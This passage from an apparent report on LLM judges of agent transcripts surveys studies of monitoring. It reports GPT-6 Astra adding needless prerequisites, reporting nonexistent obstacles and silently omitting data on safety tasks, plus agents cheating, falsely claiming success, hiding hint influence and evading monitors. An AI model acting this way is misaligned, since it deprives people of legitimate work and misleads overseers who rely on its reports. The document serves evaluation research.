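- In an intervention evaluation, the experimenters change something in the agent's environment, for example by adding a hint, and ask the judge whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process evaluation, the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems, and the judge has to say which steps the model took.
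- In an outcome-property evaluation, the experimenters can measure some property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task, and the judge has to predict it.

Judges that read the model's reasoning were substantially more effective than judges that read only its actions and final outputs in almost every setting OpenAI studied. Longer reasoning generally helped the judge more. In a separate comparison on runs by o4-mini, letting the judge think for longer also improved its performance faster when it could read o4-mini's reasoning. The main exception was Scruples, a task that tests whether a judge can spot reasoning about pleasing the user, where judges did very poorly.

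OpenAI summarises these results with a measure called g-mean², which multiplies recall by the share of clean cases that the judge correctly leaves alone:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A judge with 90% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A judge that flags everything scores 0 because it flags every clean case, and so does one that flags nothing, because it has no recall. Tossing a coin scores 0.25, so a low score above zero doesn't necessarily show skill.

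For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI used an updated version of these evaluations, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. It gave Sol three views of each run. One had the inputs and the reasoning, another had the inputs, actions and outputs, and the last had everything. Sol again did substantially better with the two views that included the reasoning than with the one that left it out.

The individual tests show why the size of the benefit varies. On a set of impossible coding tasks, Sol's reasoning tended to describe a workaround openly as bypassing the constraint, while Astra's often described it as ordinary restructuring of the code. This made the judge more likely to miss Astra's workarounds, but OpenAI doesn't take the wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

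Reasoning can also cause false alarms. In the same tasks, the judge wrongly flagged some of Sol's clean runs because the reasoning described tricks that the model had tried and then reverted. People also consider bad ideas when they solve hard problems, so a judge needs to check whether the model acted on them.

In one set of health questions, the experimenters' intervention changed Astra's answers, but the reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification for them. Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did. A judge that reads only the reasoning therefore also has a partial view, because it can miss an admission that appears only in the visible reply. In another test, about whether an agent had the user's consent, the judge sometimes disagreed with the correct label because it saw only the reasoning and not a later message in which the user gave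 approval.

### A judge that did worse with the reasoning

A UK AISI test suggests the opposite. According to Exame, the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November 2026 model, reports that UK AISI used that model to judge records from a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it received only the record of actions, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning.

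An ideal judge would never do worse with extra text, because it would ignore whatever didn't help, but this judge evidently didn't ignore it. The card doesn't explain why or give the number of records. With separate samples of 40 records per condition, the 32-point difference would have a margin of error of about 20 points. With 400 per condition, the margin would be about 6, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless the test was very small. The two miss rates also don't show whether the judge became worse at recognising violations or just more reluctant to flag anything. An evaluator would need its false-alarm rates on clean records in both conditions to distinguish these explanations.

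One plausible explanation is that the reasoning persuades the judge. A judge that sees an agent take a credential may flag it, but may accept the action if it first reads three paragraphs arguing that the credential is within the task's scope. The added length could also have distracted the judge. UK AISI points to correlated failures, meaning that models from the same family may share blind spots. An argument that persuaded GPT-6 Astra to act might also persuade GPT-6.2 Astra.

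A shared developer can't be the whole explanation, though. In OpenAI's September evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol also judged a model from its own developer, and seeing the reasoning helped it overall. The effect might depend on how similar the two models are, or on whether the violations are easy to excuse. The obvious experiment is to give the same records to a judge from a different developer.

OpenAI's access rules hindered that kind of experiment. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked UK AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. UK AISI says that this made its evaluations less effective and less comparable. The restriction reduces effectiveness because an evaluator who suspects that a judge shares the agent's blind spots can't check this by switching to a judge from another company.

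The 19% and 51% figures come from one judge, one agent and one simulation, and most of the other evidence favours including the reasoning. But they are a good reason not to replace a judge that sees only the actions with one that reads everything. An evaluator can use both judges and send a run for review if either flags it. In UK AISI's test, this rule would have missed at most 19% of the violations, because it keeps every flag from the actions-only judge. It requires a second call for each run and can produce more false alarms, at a rate up to the sum of the two judges' false-alarm rates.

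### Reasoning that doesn't mention the decision

Even the complete reasoning may leave out what influenced the model's answer. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models test questions with hints about the answer and measured how often the models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Exame reports that the average was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and didn't mention the hint.

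Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape a model's written reasoning without the model mentioning it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 75% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning was useless, since a judge may be able to see a hint's effect in the argument even if the model never says "the hint suggests B".

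How much a model writes down depends partly on how much it needs to. A language model can perform only a limited number of consecutive computation steps for each token it generates. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues that the Frontier Model Forum cites, shows that if a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and continue from them. A long plan is therefore more likely to leave traces in the reasoning than a simple choice. The agent in the invented run could have done its search-and-replace without writing anything about the test, because the task needed no long calculation.

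Newer models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. When OpenAI prevented GPT-6 Astra from doing so, it could complete many more tasks than earlier models could under the same restriction. UK AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have increased about tenfold. According to Inc. Russia, an OpenAI study of the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra attributes the decline in transparency to design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing power, as well as to greater ability. A judge that worked well on a 2025 model's reasoning may therefore have less reasoning to assess from a 2026 model.

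In August 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on some safety research. The model added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. According to OpenAI's November report on this, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the reasoning in most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's automated monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

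The researchers then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, gives the size of Astra's gap after the researchers removed successive groups of runs.

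| Runs included | Gap in checklist items completed |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| After removing explicit refusals | 5 points |
| After also removing stated decisions to conceal the withholding of help | 4.7 points |
| After also removing any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

A judge that looked for a stated decision to hold back would have found only a small part of the problem. Ethical doubts were a much better clue, but they don't prove that doubt caused the poor work in any particular run. In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning expressed ethical doubt in 7.9% of safety-related tasks but stated a decision to withhold help silently in only 0.25% of safety requests. A judge that flagged every doubt would raise roughly thirty times as many flags as one that flagged only stated decisions, and nobody knows how many of the extra flags would be correct.

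In one session, a researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention the omission in its summary. Astra wrote this decision down, so OpenAI could tell that the omission was deliberate. Without that record, a judge could still have found the omission by comparing the request with the exported file, but not the reason for it.

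OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or strategically obstruct safety research, and it considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. It acknowledges that Astra may have had motives it never wrote down. The paired tasks established that the work was worse whatever Astra's motives were, because they compared what it produced, not its stated reasons.

UK AISI also found that models often cheated without reasoning about it. It gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking challenges with clear rules and didn't prompt any of them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the share of runs with cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking the models afterwards wasn't reliable either, because they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than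 half of the cases. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, UK AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated judge, which reads both reasoning and actions, may have missed some cases.

Follow-up questions can still be useful if the judge can read how the model reasons about them. In its 2025 study, OpenAI kept the original request, reasoning and answer in the model's context and then asked about its behaviour, for example whether it had made meaningful use of a hint. Giving the judge the new reasoning improved its results, especially when the model had reasoned little the first time. Giving it only the new answer helped less, so the models' answers apparently revealed less than their reasoning. These results are preliminary. The method also requires access to the same model and its original reasoning, which an evaluator may no longer have for an old run.

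Reasoning that never mentions a decision, like an empty log, can have several explanations. If the agent in the invented run had written nothing about the test, the judge still couldn't conclude that the agent's edit was accidental.

### Comparing models with different reasoning

Suppose an evaluator runs models A and B 1,000 times each, and each model breaks a rule in 100 runs. For both models, the violation is visible in the tool calls in 60 of these runs, only in the reasoning in 30, and nowhere in the other 10. Model A's provider supplies the full reasoning. Model B's provider supplies a summary, which preserves the evidence in 10 of those 30 runs. A judge that catches every visible violation will flag 90 of A's runs and 70 of B's.

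The full reasoning may also produce false alarms. Suppose the judge flags 45 of A's clean runs because the reasoning discusses breaking the rule before rejecting the idea. B's reasoning contains such passages equally often, but its summaries leave them out.

| What the judge reads | Flag rate, model A | Flag rate, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Acts only | 6% | 6% |
| Acts and the available reasoning | 9% | 7% |
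| The same, with false alarms from rejected ideas | 13.5% | 7% |

The two models behave identically, but A appears almost twice as bad in the last row. If customers or regulators relied on that comparison, they would penalise A's provider for supplying more information, which would give the provider a reason to switch to summaries.

The fairest simple solution is to compare the models on what the evaluator can see for both, usually their actions, and to report anything found only in the reasoning separately. Apollo Research did roughly this with GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so for awareness of being evaluated it compared Astra with an older model, GPT-5.5. At one setting, the rates were 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's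 models in 2025, it did not prioritise precise numerical comparisons, partly because it lacked access to those models' private reasoning.

Comparing models' acts can still mislead, because one model's violations may be easier to see in its tool calls than another's. If UK AISI's cheating rates are lower bounds, for example, the models could rank differently by their true rates. The ranking would be least reliable for models with similar measured rates, such as GPT-5.5 at 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%.

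Having the full reasoning for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and judged misalignment from the models' reasoning. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. But in other tests, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is shorter and often omits or weakens the evidence a judge needs. Some of the reduction could therefore come from Astra writing less about what it was doing.

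Other results suggest that much of the improvement is real. One test measures whether an agent that runs into a restriction, such as an access error, tries to get around it. A judge can see this from the agent's actions. Sol tried in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, so these results can't confirm the exact 53%, but the difference is in the same direction and doesn't depend on what either model wrote in its reasoning.

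In the replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. Missing reasoning probably makes this difference look smaller than it is, because Astra may leave more of its thinking unwritten. OpenAI also compared serious flags after excluding tasks where either model had voiced such awareness, and Astra still received about 57% fewer than Sol. Awareness that neither model wrote down could still affect this comparison.

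If each developer allowed only its own models to read its full reasoning, an evaluator comparing two developers would have to use a different judge for each. A difference in flag rates could then come from the agents' behaviour, the amount of reasoning they write, or the judges. Having both judges read the same transcripts without reasoning would show how much their judgements of the agents' actions differ, but not how differently they respond to an agent's justifications.

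## Leaving out files, end states and other products of the run

An agent's artifacts often never enter the transcript, unlike its messages, tool output and reasoning. The transcript may also lack context the judge needs, such as a file the user attached or the task designers' intended solution.

| Missing item | What the judge uses instead | What the judge can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The final code change | The edit commands and the agent's summary | A change that a script made, or an edit that the agent later undid |
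| The database after the run | A tool's confirmation message | A wrong value, or a record that never saved |
| A screenshot | The agent's description of the page | The wrong item on the right page |
| An attachment | The file's name | A requirement that appears only in the file |
| Test results | The agent's statement that the tests pass | A failure, or a test that the agent changed |
| The rules or a reference solution | General knowledge | A plausible answer that is wrong for this task |

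Without the files, end state and other products of a run, the judge largely grades the agent's account of its work. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) gives an example from online shopping. A user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row, but wrote in its reasoning that it was in the second row. The judge had no screenshot, so it accepted the agent's description and passed the run. In another run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its explanation.

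An agent can also mislead a judge by reporting accurately on a weak check. According to *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, agents often confirm that a file exists or that a command returned successfully without checking whether the file has the right contents. An agent can therefore truthfully report that it saved a spreadsheet even if the spreadsheet lacks a required column.

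### Claims of success that the end state contradicts

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents claim success after failing. The larger of its two data sets has 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models on tau2-bench, a benchmark that compares the final state of each run with the state the task requires. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message, using patterns such as "successfully" for claims of success and "I cannot" for admissions of failure. In 616 failures (36%), the agent claimed to have completed an action that had not happened, which Advani calls false success. In 753 (44%), it admitted the failure, and the other 361 were unclear. A manual check of 200 labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

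The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 45–48% in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the state independently. Advani suggests that this check may discourage false claims, but telecom was the only domain that had one, and it also differs from the others in other ways.

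The second data set comes from AppWorld, where coding agents work with personal apps such as email and payments. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish, so Advani did not have to interpret their wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 75.8% said "success". This figure covers only two agent designs. It excludes two others that always record success, as well as 3,120 runs with no recorded status.

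How far a judge can trust a claim of success depends on the agent. *CodeActionBench* (2026) compares the claims of agents that control robots with an independent check, over 75 attempts per agent. One agent claimed success 57 times and was right 54 times. A second was right in 36 of 49 claims and a third in 30 of 41, or about 73% each. A judge that believed every claim would give the first agent a success rate of 76%, close to the true 73%, but would give the second 65%, when the true rate was 49%. The measured gap between these two agents would be 11 percentage points instead of 24.

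Advani also tested whether language models could spot false successes by reading the transcripts. Five judges read 295 tau2-bench runs with several prompts. Advani measured their performance by AUROC, here the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message, compared with 0.58 when the message was included. Four of the five judges did better without the message, though some of the gains were tiny. The judges tended to give higher failure scores to agents that admitted failing than to agents that falsely claimed success.

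Missing artifacts can't fully explain these results. The judges did not see the final database, but they saw the tool calls and their output, from which a careful reader could often have worked out what had changed. Giving Sonnet the full task specification did not help (0.63). A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs reached about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data, so the transcripts contained useful clues. When the classifier flagged 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge.

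But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its AUROC fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. Its training labels also came partly from the end-state check. So an evaluator still needs the end states of some runs to use such a classifier on a new kind of task.

The best AUROC for judges in Advani's AppWorld test, 0.54, is less informative. Every run in that test had failed, and the AUROC measured how well a judge separated runs where the agent falsely claimed success from runs where it admitted failure. A judge that correctly failed every run with equal confidence would have scored 0.5.

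### Right results reached the wrong way

Evaluators still need the transcript when they can check the end state, because the end state is also only a partial view. In Mohammadi's support desk, an agent that skips the eligibility check before issuing a full-price refund produces the same refund as one that follows the procedure, so inspecting the refund cannot distinguish them.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often agents reach the right state while breaking rules. Three models attempted the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, four times each. GPT-5 judged every run using the full transcript, the company's policy and the expected result. A success counted only if the agent had also followed the policy, described it correctly, done what it said it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and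 answered their questions.

| Model and domain | Right end state | Right end state and all six checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved at least one violation. Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking in retail when only the end state is judged, but the order reverses when violations are counted. Counting violations also lowers measured consistency. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the retail tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%.

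Many of these violations are false statements rather than forbidden actions. In the airline tasks, 48% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations were misstatements of the policy. Mistral-Large-3's most common problem there was misreporting data, including refund amounts it had calculated wrongly. Such statements misinform the customer but, like the invented promises that Mohammadi's judges accepted, don't change the database.

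Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge marked as violations and confirmed 94–95% of them. They did not report a similar review of the successes that the judge cleared, so the true share of violations could be higher. GPT-5 was both a judge and one of the agents, which may have favoured it in the comparison.

The same reading exposed flaws in the benchmark's checks. Some task definitions left out legitimate ways of helping the customer, and the database comparison penalised an agent that used one. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry out the action. This produced some accidental successes.

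Programs that check end states can also be too strict. Lù and colleagues found that the official checks for several web benchmarks passed only 56% of the runs that experts considered successful. One check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a script that accepted image names such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg" but rejected an agent's image named "Mount Huashan.jpg". A judge with a single reference solution could make the same kind of mistake if it treats every difference from it as an error.

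For this reason, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) first classifies recorded failures as the agent's fault, the checker's fault or the result of a broken task. It diagnoses the agent's mistakes only when the agent was at fault. Human labels need checking too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert reviewed 30 runs that the *AgentRewardBench* annotators had labelled successful and disagreed with 8 of the labels. In one of those 8 runs, the user had asked for a desktop screenshot and the agent had chosen a mobile one.

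A well-designed check can still be much more accurate than a judge. On 120 computer-use tasks in *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the application's exact state matched human verdicts on 113, while a language model judging from the record of the run matched them on 95. The gap was larger for tasks that relied heavily on a command line, because the judge saw only a small part of the terminal.

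### What screenshots and page text add

Lù and colleagues also tested how much the final state of a web page helps a judge. They collected 1,302 runs by four agents, and experts labelled each for success, side effects and repeated actions. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini judged the runs with a screenshot of the final page, a text outline of it (its accessibility tree), both or neither. In every version, it also had the agent's actions and reasoning.

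| Final page shown as | Share of passed runs that had succeeded | Share of successful runs that passed | F1 for spotting repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown | 60.7% | 73.9% | 67.3% |
| Text outline | 61.5% | 86.1% | 58.3% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 28.4% |

The text outline helped the judge recognise successful runs, and the screenshot made its passes slightly more reliable. Having both was no better than having one. The judge detected repetition best with neither, probably because repeated clicks appear in the list of actions and the page only distracted it. GPT-4o mini is an old and small model, so newer judges may handle the extra material better. The experiment tested only the last page of each run.

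The more recent *VeriCUA* (2026) inspects the application itself and then generates checks for the task. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, it wrongly passed 13.9% of failed runs, compared with 27.9% for a judge based on a vision-language model. On AndroidWorld, the rates were 7.7% and 15.4%. Some of this improvement comes from runs on which *VeriCUA* reached no decision, 22% on OSWorld and 18% on AndroidWorld, which the comparison counts as fails. It also passed fewer of the successful OSWorld runs, 71.3% compared with 75.0%.

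### Evidence that judges have but do not verify

Research agents search for sources and write reports with citations, so judging them means comparing claims with evidence. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested how well judges do this. They used a language model to insert one error into each of a set of runs and reports by research agents, such as a citation to a source that doesn't support the claim. Two annotators confirmed that the edited version contained the error and that the original didn't. This produced 472 pairs, with 140 errors in the reasoning, 132 in the use of tools and 200 in the final report.

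Fourteen judges scored the two versions separately, and a judge was correct only if it scored the original higher. The best results were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. A tie counts as a miss, so a judge that gave every version the same score would get 0%, and a result below 50% doesn't mean that a judge did worse than a coin toss. With scores from 1 to 5, a small error in a long run can easily leave the score unchanged.

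Wang and colleagues conclude that judges are especially poor at verifying evidence. Their results for tool use support this. GPT-5.4 preferred the original in 10 of the 11 pairs where the agent had chosen the wrong tool, but in only 37% of the pairs where a claim lacked support in the retrieved sources. The runs included what the tools had returned, so the judge could have checked the claims against it. The results for reports are less clear. The best judge for unsupported or fabricated content scored 51.8%, while the best judge for incomplete or off-topic content scored only 43.1%.

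The judges did better when they assessed one step at a time. GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning errors rose from 37% to 56%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24% to 55%. An evaluator who adds source documents to what the judge sees may therefore also need to split the judge's task into smaller comparisons.

### Judges that inspect the workspace

An evaluator can let the judge look for artifacts itself instead of choosing which ones to show it. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave three coding agents 55 small AI-development tasks with a total of 365 requirements, such as saving images in a certain folder. Their judge maps the project's files, then finds and reads the ones relevant to a requirement and decides whether the agent met it. Three experts evaluated the same work and settled their disagreements by discussion. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the experts,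 with and without the record of the agent's steps.

| Judge | Record of steps | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | 84% | 65% | 60% |
| Language model | Yes | 69% | 72% | 71% |
| Agent with tools | No | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| Agent with tools | Yes | 92% | 87% | 90% |

The record of steps added at most 4 points for the judge with tools, which makes sense because most of the requirements concern what the files contain, and the judge could open the files. The record would probably matter much more for a question about conduct, such as whether the agent broke a rule. The plain language model's 84% for MetaGPT is less impressive than it looks, because MetaGPT met so few requirements that a judge that always answered no would have agreed with the experts at least 78% of the time.

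Access to the files made a large difference. When judging OpenHands, a version of the judge that could only ask a model for a verdict agreed with the experts 65% of the time. Adding the project map raised this to 76%, reading files to 82%, and locating the relevant file to 90%. Zhuge and colleagues also tried giving the judge a memory of its earlier verdicts, but this made its verdicts worse because one mistake could lead to others.

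By 2026, researchers were using such judges for many more kinds of work. A 2026 survey, also titled *Agent-as-a-Judge*, defines them as judges with at least one step that gathers evidence, verifies something specific or reassesses a judgment in light of another check. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges with and without tools on 516 runs involving web research, files, databases and office software. Tools raised F1 by 0.13 on average, to 0.72, so even the judges with tools made many mistakes.

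Some faults are almost impossible to detect without this kind of access. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) studies agents that carry out research projects, where a result may be wrong because of a unit error or because test data leaked into the training data. Its judge can rerun calculations that take little compute in a sandbox when a claim looks suspicious and reading can't settle it. The judge must also cite line numbers, file names or exact values, which a program then checks. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) applies the idea to harmful actions. In one case, a transcript that gave only the name of a group of recipients would look harmless, but the group included an external address, which the judge could find only by querying the group's membership.

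A judge can find the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges the full record of each run and tools to query databases, run code and inspect files. They then added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge had got right without it. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still failed the run.

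The two Claude judges reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note in 67% and 75% of these reversals. Placing the note among the agent's own messages roughly halved its effect. An evaluator who has a preliminary verdict, perhaps from a cheaper judge, should therefore not show it to the final judge.

### What inspection cannot recover, and what it costs

A judge that inspects a workspace sees only what is there at the time. Suppose the agent in the invented run had restored the test file after the test suite passed. A judge that looked only at the files would find nothing wrong, because the final file would match the original, but the transcript could still show both edits. If instead the transcript were missing the edit but the changed file remained, the judge could find the change by comparing the file with the original. To catch both cases, the judge needs the transcript and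 the files, or copies of the files from several points in the run. Once the agent has overwritten an earlier version, it is too late to copy it.

When the environment no longer exists, an evaluator can sometimes rebuild it by repeating the agent's actions. Shi and colleagues did this for their file, database and office tasks. They first removed office tasks with unstable states, such as those where a feedback window might pop up, and kept only tasks that ended the same way each time. Many real tasks would fail that test. If an agent used a live website or a date-dependent program, repeating its actions may produce a different end state, and the judge would then be assessing that state instead of the one the original run produced.

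The judge can also change the evidence. Running a test suite may create files, and opening a message may mark it as read. The judge in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* avoids this by working after the run with read-only access. A judge that needs to run code can work on a copy of the evidence.

In Zhuge and colleagues' study, the judge with tools took 118 minutes and cost $30.58, while the plain language model took 11 minutes and cost $29.63. The experts needed 86.5 hours, which would cost about $1,300 at $15 an hour. These figures leave out the cost of keeping each environment available until the judge has finished, which could be substantial for thousands of runs with large databases or virtual machines. Saving the code changes, the relevant database records and a final screenshot before deleting the environment is much cheaper, but it works only if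 the evaluator knows in advance what the judge will need.

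## Measuring how much a loss changes the verdicts

Removing a passage from a transcript can reverse the verdict, but how often this happens depends on the agent, the judge and the question. An evaluator who plans to judge thousands of runs from a reduced view can first test that view on a few hundred, by giving the same judge the full and the reduced view of each run and comparing the verdicts.

### Comparing two views of the same runs

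The comparison has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of runs and save the list, so that both views cover the same runs.
2. Build both views and check on a few runs that they differ only in the material under test.
3. Give both views to the same version of the judge in one session, with the same question, answer format and settings.
4. Judge every run at least twice from each view.
5. Count how often verdicts differ between the views and within each view, and report the changes by direction and by type of question.

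Evaluation software can help or hinder this measurement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, runs its evaluations on a platform called Hawk. According to METR's *Running Scout Scans*, Hawk can judge a saved list of transcripts, and the scan fails if it would judge fewer transcripts than the list contains. But if the evaluator names several candidate judge models, Hawk gives each evaluation to the first model with permission to read it, so different runs can have different judges. The scans also read only the logs, so an evaluator who wants the full view to include the agent's final files has to supply them another way.

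The prompt sometimes has to change with what the judge can see. Mohammadi told the reply-only judge that not seeing the steps was no evidence of a failure, and dropped that sentence when the judge could see the steps, because it would have been false. An evaluator who has to change the wording can measure its effect separately by testing both versions of the prompt on the same view.

### The judge's own noise

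A judge can give different verdicts on identical text, so some verdicts would differ between the two views even if the removed material didn't matter. In Mohammadi's study, a software update changed the reply-only judge's verdict on 111 of 400 runs and lowered its recall by up to 54 percentage points. If Mohammadi had judged one view before the update and the other after it, the update's effect would have looked like an effect of the view.

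The same update changed only 8 of 400 verdicts for the judge that saw every step. The two judges also had different instructions, but the contrast is a good reason to measure noise separately for each view. Repeating the judgments within one session would not have revealed the problem, because the judge was almost perfectly consistent within a session. The evaluator therefore needs to repeat the whole comparison after any change to the judge or its software.

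Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely token each time, does not guarantee identical verdicts either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models each grade the same 15 items three times at temperature zero. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the self-agreement scores were 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Some evaluators can't control the temperature. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) ran three of their four judges through a service that set the temperature and did not report it.

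Noise also depends on how close the decision is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models 50 times per question which of two good answers was better, for 29 questions. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, so a 43–7 split gives 14%. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but about a third of the questions had no flips and one reached 56%. The order of the answers varied between trials, which may have caused some of the flips.

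Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found much less noise on a clearer question. They asked coding agents to review sets of files and used a program to check which files each agent had opened. For the 774 runs in which the agent had skipped files, a judge decided whether the agent's report admitted this, left it out or falsely claimed a complete review. The judge read the same input eight times for each run, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of runs. A single verdict differed from the majority about 2.3% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about whether a report had made a false claim or only failed to mention the skipped files. Counting both as misleading, 80.4% of reports were misleading, and this share changed by less than a percentage point when Smyth and colleagues redrew each run's verdict at random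 from its eight samples.

An evaluator can subtract the noise from the comparison. Here is an invented result for 500 runs:

| Verdicts compared | Runs where they differ |
|---|---|
| Two from the full view | 15 (3%) |
| Two from the reduced view | 25 (5%) |
| One from each view | 60 (12%) |

The average disagreement within a view is 4%, so about 8 of the 12 percentage points come from the change of view. To see why, let p be the probability that the judge flags a particular run from the full view, and q the probability that it flags it from the reduced view. Two full-view verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), two reduced-view verdicts with probability 2q(1 − q), and one of each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average within-view figure from the between-view figure leaves

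(p − q)²

This is 0 if the view makes no difference to that run and 1 if it always reverses the verdict. The formula assumes that the judge's calls are independent.

Two verdicts per view are enough for this purpose because the noise averages out over many runs. Settling an individual close case takes more verdicts. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 votes on average to have a 95% probability of matching the 50-vote result.

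### Which verdicts change

The evaluator can conclude little from the 60 changed verdicts without knowing their direction. Suppose the judge flagged 48 of those runs only from the full view and 12 only from the reduced view. The reduction then lowers the flag rate by 36 runs in 500, or 7.2 points. If the view made no difference, changes in each direction would be equally likely. The exact McNemar test therefore calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For 48 to 12, this would almost never happen. For the 10–2 split that Mohammadi found on invented promises, it would happen about 4% of the time.

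If 30 verdicts changed in each direction, the flag rate would be the same from both views, even though 12% of the verdicts had changed. That might be acceptable for estimating a rate, but not for deciding which runs to investigate. Results can also differ greatly between questions. If removing tool output changes 2% of verdicts on whether the agent refused and 20% of verdicts on whether its report was true, reporting only the 11% average would hide that difference.

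The judge's reasons matter too. Shah and colleagues asked judges to check answers that cited internet standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. They counted a fault as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason. They also included similar but correct answers, such as the same citation for a date before the replacement existed, to identify judges that object to any old standard. In one view, judges saw only the titles, dates and summaries of both standards. Another view added a line from a record of replacements, but the relevant entry had been deleted, so the record listed the old standard as still in force.

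| Judge | Caught from the texts alone, of 24 | Caught with the incomplete record, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

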